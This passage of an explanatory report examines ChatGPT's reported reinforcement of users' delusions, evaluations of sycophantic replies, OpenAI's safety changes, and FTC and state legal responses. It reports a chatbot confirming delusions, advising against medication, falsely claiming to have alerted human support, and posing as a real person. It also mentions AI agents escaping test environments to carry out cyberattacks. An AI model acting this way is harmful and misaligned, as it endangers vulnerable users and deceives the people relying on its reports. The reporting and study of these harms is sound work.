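Elaine Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT independently on 28 and 29 August 2025, before this update. They gave three versions 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 ordinary ones, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic messages than for the ordinary ones with the free version, and about nine times higher with the paid version of GPT-5. The researchers called the error rate "unacceptable in a clinical or public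 health context", according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). They used single messages, so they couldn't measure how ChatGPT behaves after hours of conversation.

Outside tests show that later models have improved. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of its replies, less than a third of GPT-4o's rate. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while four models whose weights anyone can download did so in 41% to 61%. However, the simulated conversations lasted only 16 turns, whereas many of the complaints describe weeks of use. GPT-5.4 also became more likely to give delusional replies as Moore and colleagues lengthened the conversation history.

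OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations, and a planned feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support. In May, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 50% and 16%, respectively.

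OpenAI doesn't say how often the model failed before these improvements, so outsiders can't work out how often it still fails. The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so someone like the Virginia Beach user, who feared assassination but reported no wish to hurt anyone, might never trigger one.

Critics object that OpenAI is mostly evaluating its own work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published an opinion article about the company in the New York Times the day after the October announcement. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases, and to publish safety results even when they are bad. Østergaard goes further and asks for central regulation. He calls it "simply too risky" to let companies decide whether their own chatbots are safe enough, according to Aarhus University's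 account of the Danish study.

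## What could the FTC do, and what has it done?

The FTC can sue a company for breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI over the kind of harm the complainants describe. In September 2025 the agency began a study of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. In 2026 it opened a separate investigation of AI companies that seems to be mainly about security incidents. Eight states have sued OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT reinforces delusions.

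### Deception and unfairness

A practice can break Section 5 by being deceptive or by being unfair, and the FTC only has to prove one of these.

The FTC explained how it judges deception in a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

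A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers had no reasonable way to avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The five commissioners set out this three-part test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and according to the FTC, Congress wrote the letter's principles into law in 1994.

In its 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", which is discouraging for anyone whose complaint is about distress. But the commissioners added in a footnote that emotional effects "might possibly be considered" in an extreme case with clear evidence of tangible injury. They compared this to the law that stops debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls.

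Risks to health and safety fit the test more easily. The commissioners cited a company that had given away razor blades in a way that let small children reach them. They also said that a practice that creates a significant risk of concrete harm can cause substantial injury, even before the harm happens. A complainant who stopped taking medication would therefore have a stronger unfairness claim than one who felt betrayed.

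### The false promise of human help

The Pennsylvania user alleges that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have alerted human support. If the chat log confirms this, the complaint fits a deception case fairly well. The user says they kept waiting for help, which would make the claim material. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the wait raised the user's blood pressure.

OpenAI could object that the claim wasn't the company's. No employee wrote it, and a court might see a language model's error as a product defect rather than a statement by its maker. The FTC has hinted at a broader view. In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), it asked chatbot companies, as part of its study, about representations they have "disseminated or caused to be disseminated", including statements delivered through their chatbots. But this wording comes from a request for information, and a court wouldn't have to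 agree with it.

OpenAI could also point to its warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This defense seems weaker, because a reasonable person might expect a chatbot to get a date wrong but not to invent a message to the company's support team.

Finally, OpenAI could argue that one bad conversation isn't a business practice. But ChatGPT repeatedly made a similar false claim in the Brooks case, which suggests that it has done so with more than one user. The FTC would still want to know how often this happened, and OpenAI has the logs needed to find out.

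### The reinforced delusion

If ChatGPT plainly confirmed the Virginia Beach user's fear of an assassination plot, the FTC could try to treat this as deception too. OpenAI would probably reply that a reasonable consumer doesn't rely on a chatbot to uncover such a plot. The FTC can judge a claim from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group if a company targets that group, but there is no sign that OpenAI targeted people with delusions.

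Under the unfairness test, all three parts would be contested.

The user's fear and isolation are emotional harms, which the FTC doesn't ordinarily count. Going more than 24 hours without sleep is closer to a health risk, and so is being told not to take medication, as the Utah mother alleges ChatGPT told her son. The FTC would also have to connect the injury to ChatGPT, and the medical evidence on causation is mixed.

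OpenAI could argue that the user could have avoided the injury by closing the app. However, the commissioners recognized in 1980 that some sellers exert undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as cancer patients offered fake cures. Someone who is losing touch with reality may find it just as hard to avoid injury. But the commissioners said they would use this argument only against practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury, and a chatbot that agrees too readily is far less coercive than a salesman with a fake cure.

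Whether the harm outweighs the benefits depends on which practice the FTC challenges. If it challenges offering ChatGPT at all, it would be very hard to show that the harm outweighs the benefits to hundreds of millions of users. The FTC would do better to challenge something narrower, such as releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the April 2025 update it withdrew had large benefits, but most of the complaints don't fit the dates of that update.

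The agency's current leaders seem more likely to bring a deception case. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he would apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising to chatbots rather than invent new doctrines. Most of the agency's AI cases under Ferguson have been about false claims, such as DoNotPay's advertisement for the "world's first robot lawyer". In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to write fake reviews, because it thought the original case unduly burdened innovation.

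A successful case might not bring the complainants any money. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that for forty years the agency obtained most refunds in fraud cases through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court then ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section doesn't let the agency recover money for consumers when a company violates Section 5. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, but the FTC could more easily get the warnings and limits the Belle Glade user wanted than the compensation the Virginia Beach user wanted.

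### The study of companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced that it was sending 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders compel companies to give the FTC information for an industry study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. The three commissioners voted unanimously to issue them.

The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Each company had 45 days to answer, and one of its officials had to swear to the answers.

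The order defines an AI companion broadly enough to include ChatGPT, even though it is a general-purpose chatbot. The definition covers any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment.

One of the order's 23 numbered sections is about complaints. For complaints about a chatbot's replies, the FTC asks each company for:

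- the number it received each month, by topic and age group
- the number it escalated, investigated or resolved each month
- the ways in which people can complain, and the company's procedures for dealing with them.

The companies must also hand over the complaints themselves, without identifying details, when the complaints concern certain subjects. One is "negative impacts", which the FTC defines as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's replies, design or use. Employees' concerns about such effects are included too. An adult's complaint to OpenAI about a delusion should therefore be in the material the FTC receives.

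Harm to adults will be harder to count, because the FTC asks for the number of complaints that suggest harm to a child or teenager, but not for an equivalent number for adults. Everyone aged 25 or older is in a single age group. The FTC will have the text of adults' complaints, but someone will have to read and sort them.

### Did the complaints prompt the study?

There is no public evidence that the complaints prompted the FTC's orders. The orders went out soon after the seven complaints that Wired counted, which suggests a link, but the FTC gave other reasons for issuing them.

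The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* bases the study on "media reports" that companies had released AI companions without doing enough to protect children's safety and privacy. Its examples include obscene role-play with minors and instructions for violent acts. It doesn't mention delusions or the FTC's complaint database, Consumer Sentinel.

Two commissioners published their own reasons. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Meador cites the lawsuit over his death and newspaper reports about chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. He calls chatbots "products like any other" and says the FTC should act if later law enforcement inquiries show that companies have broken the law.

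*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) also cites press reports about young users. Holyoak had been urging the FTC to study the subject for months and referred to speeches from April and June 2025. This makes the complaints a less likely cause, since several complainants wrote to the FTC after the April speech.

The complainants' ages also suggest that the complaints were not the reason for the FTC's study. Those who alleged psychological harm and whose ages are known were all adults, mostly in their thirties, with one in their early sixties. If the FTC had designed the study around them, it would probably have asked more about adults.

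The complaints could still have had a smaller influence on the study. FTC staff can search Consumer Sentinel, and reporters' FOIA requests had drawn the agency's attention to the ChatGPT complaints by August, so staff may have read them while drafting the questions. But the commissioners' stated reasons are enough to explain the study without the complaints.

### A request to include older adults

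In February 2026 Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), asked Ferguson to extend the study to older adults and people with disabilities. They had noticed that the FTC, in its resolution, named "children and the elderly" as vulnerable groups but then put everyone over 24 in one category. The Virginia Beach user, for example, would be in the same group as a 25-year-old.

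The senators' main example was Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor from New Jersey. A chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him an address where they could meet. He was fatally injured on the way there.

This case is closer to the FTC complaints than most of the commissioners' examples, because an adult came to harm after believing what a chatbot told him. But the senators, like the commissioners, relied on news reports and research rather than complaints to the agency. They asked for a briefing by 27 February. In his later remarks to MLex, Ferguson did not indicate that he had widened the study.

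Ferguson made those remarks in June 2026. He said the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving. A 6(b) study usually takes about five years, but he hoped to publish this one "sometime next year", meaning 2027.

Ferguson also wanted to understand chatbots before taking companies to court, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He thought the companies' answers would show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the FTC judge whether the companies' claims about their chatbots are false. So the study could still lead to a deception case, although that isn't its formal purpose.

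### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

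Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source also said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify and to send demands to other organizations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the demands and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, but declined to comment further.

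It is easy to confuse this investigation with the study, because OpenAI has to answer questions in both:

| | Companion chatbot study | 2026 investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| Companies | Seven, including OpenAI but not Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Type of demand | 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
| Purpose | To understand the industry | To gather evidence of possible violations |
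| Main concern | Harm to children and teenagers | Security incidents and safeguards |
| What comes next | A report, which Ferguson expects in 2027 | Possibly executives' testimony, then a decision on whether to sue |

The investigation could matter more to the complainants, since it can lead directly to a lawsuit. The FTC could use the documents on marketing and safeguards to check what OpenAI promised users about safety. But no public account of the demands mentions delusions, emotional manipulation or the complaints to the FTC, so the evidence doesn't support saying that the agency is now investigating "AI psychosis".

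### Eight states sue OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, the same day the FTC sent its demands. They filed separately in their own state courts. All except Arizona's are Republicans.

The states' allegations are much closer to the FTC complaints. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abusing that trust by reinforcing their delusions. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that the states accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents, which is similar to the Utah mother's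 complaint that it told her son his parents were dangerous.

Besides delusions, the states make allegations in these lawsuits about suicide, violence, medical advice and AI agents that hacked other companies, and they give particular attention to children. Press accounts of the lawsuits don't mention the FTC complaints. State attorneys general can search Consumer Sentinel, so they may have read the complaints. But Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa cited lawsuits by parents in its case.

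State officials had been worried about delusions for some time. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies to demand better safeguards. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* notes that the letter followed a Connecticut lawsuit that blamed a murder-suicide on delusions allegedly caused by AI. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and Ferguson told MLex that he had "respect for that".

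The eight states rely on their own consumer protection laws, which resemble Section 5. They mainly argue that OpenAI sold a dangerous product and misled people about its safety. This argument avoids one problem with the Pennsylvania complaint, because OpenAI can't blame its public statements about safety on a language model's error.

The states can also ask for more than the FTC could easily get. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). New Mexico won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

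OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It said no system is perfect and that it would work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. Fortune notes that all of the states' allegations may date from before then, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

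Apart from the break reminders, this reply has little to do with adults who developed delusions. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that the company has since improved its safeguards. The argument about existing crises could be strong if a state has to prove that ChatGPT caused someone's delusion, but it would help much less against a claim that OpenAI misled the public about what it knew.
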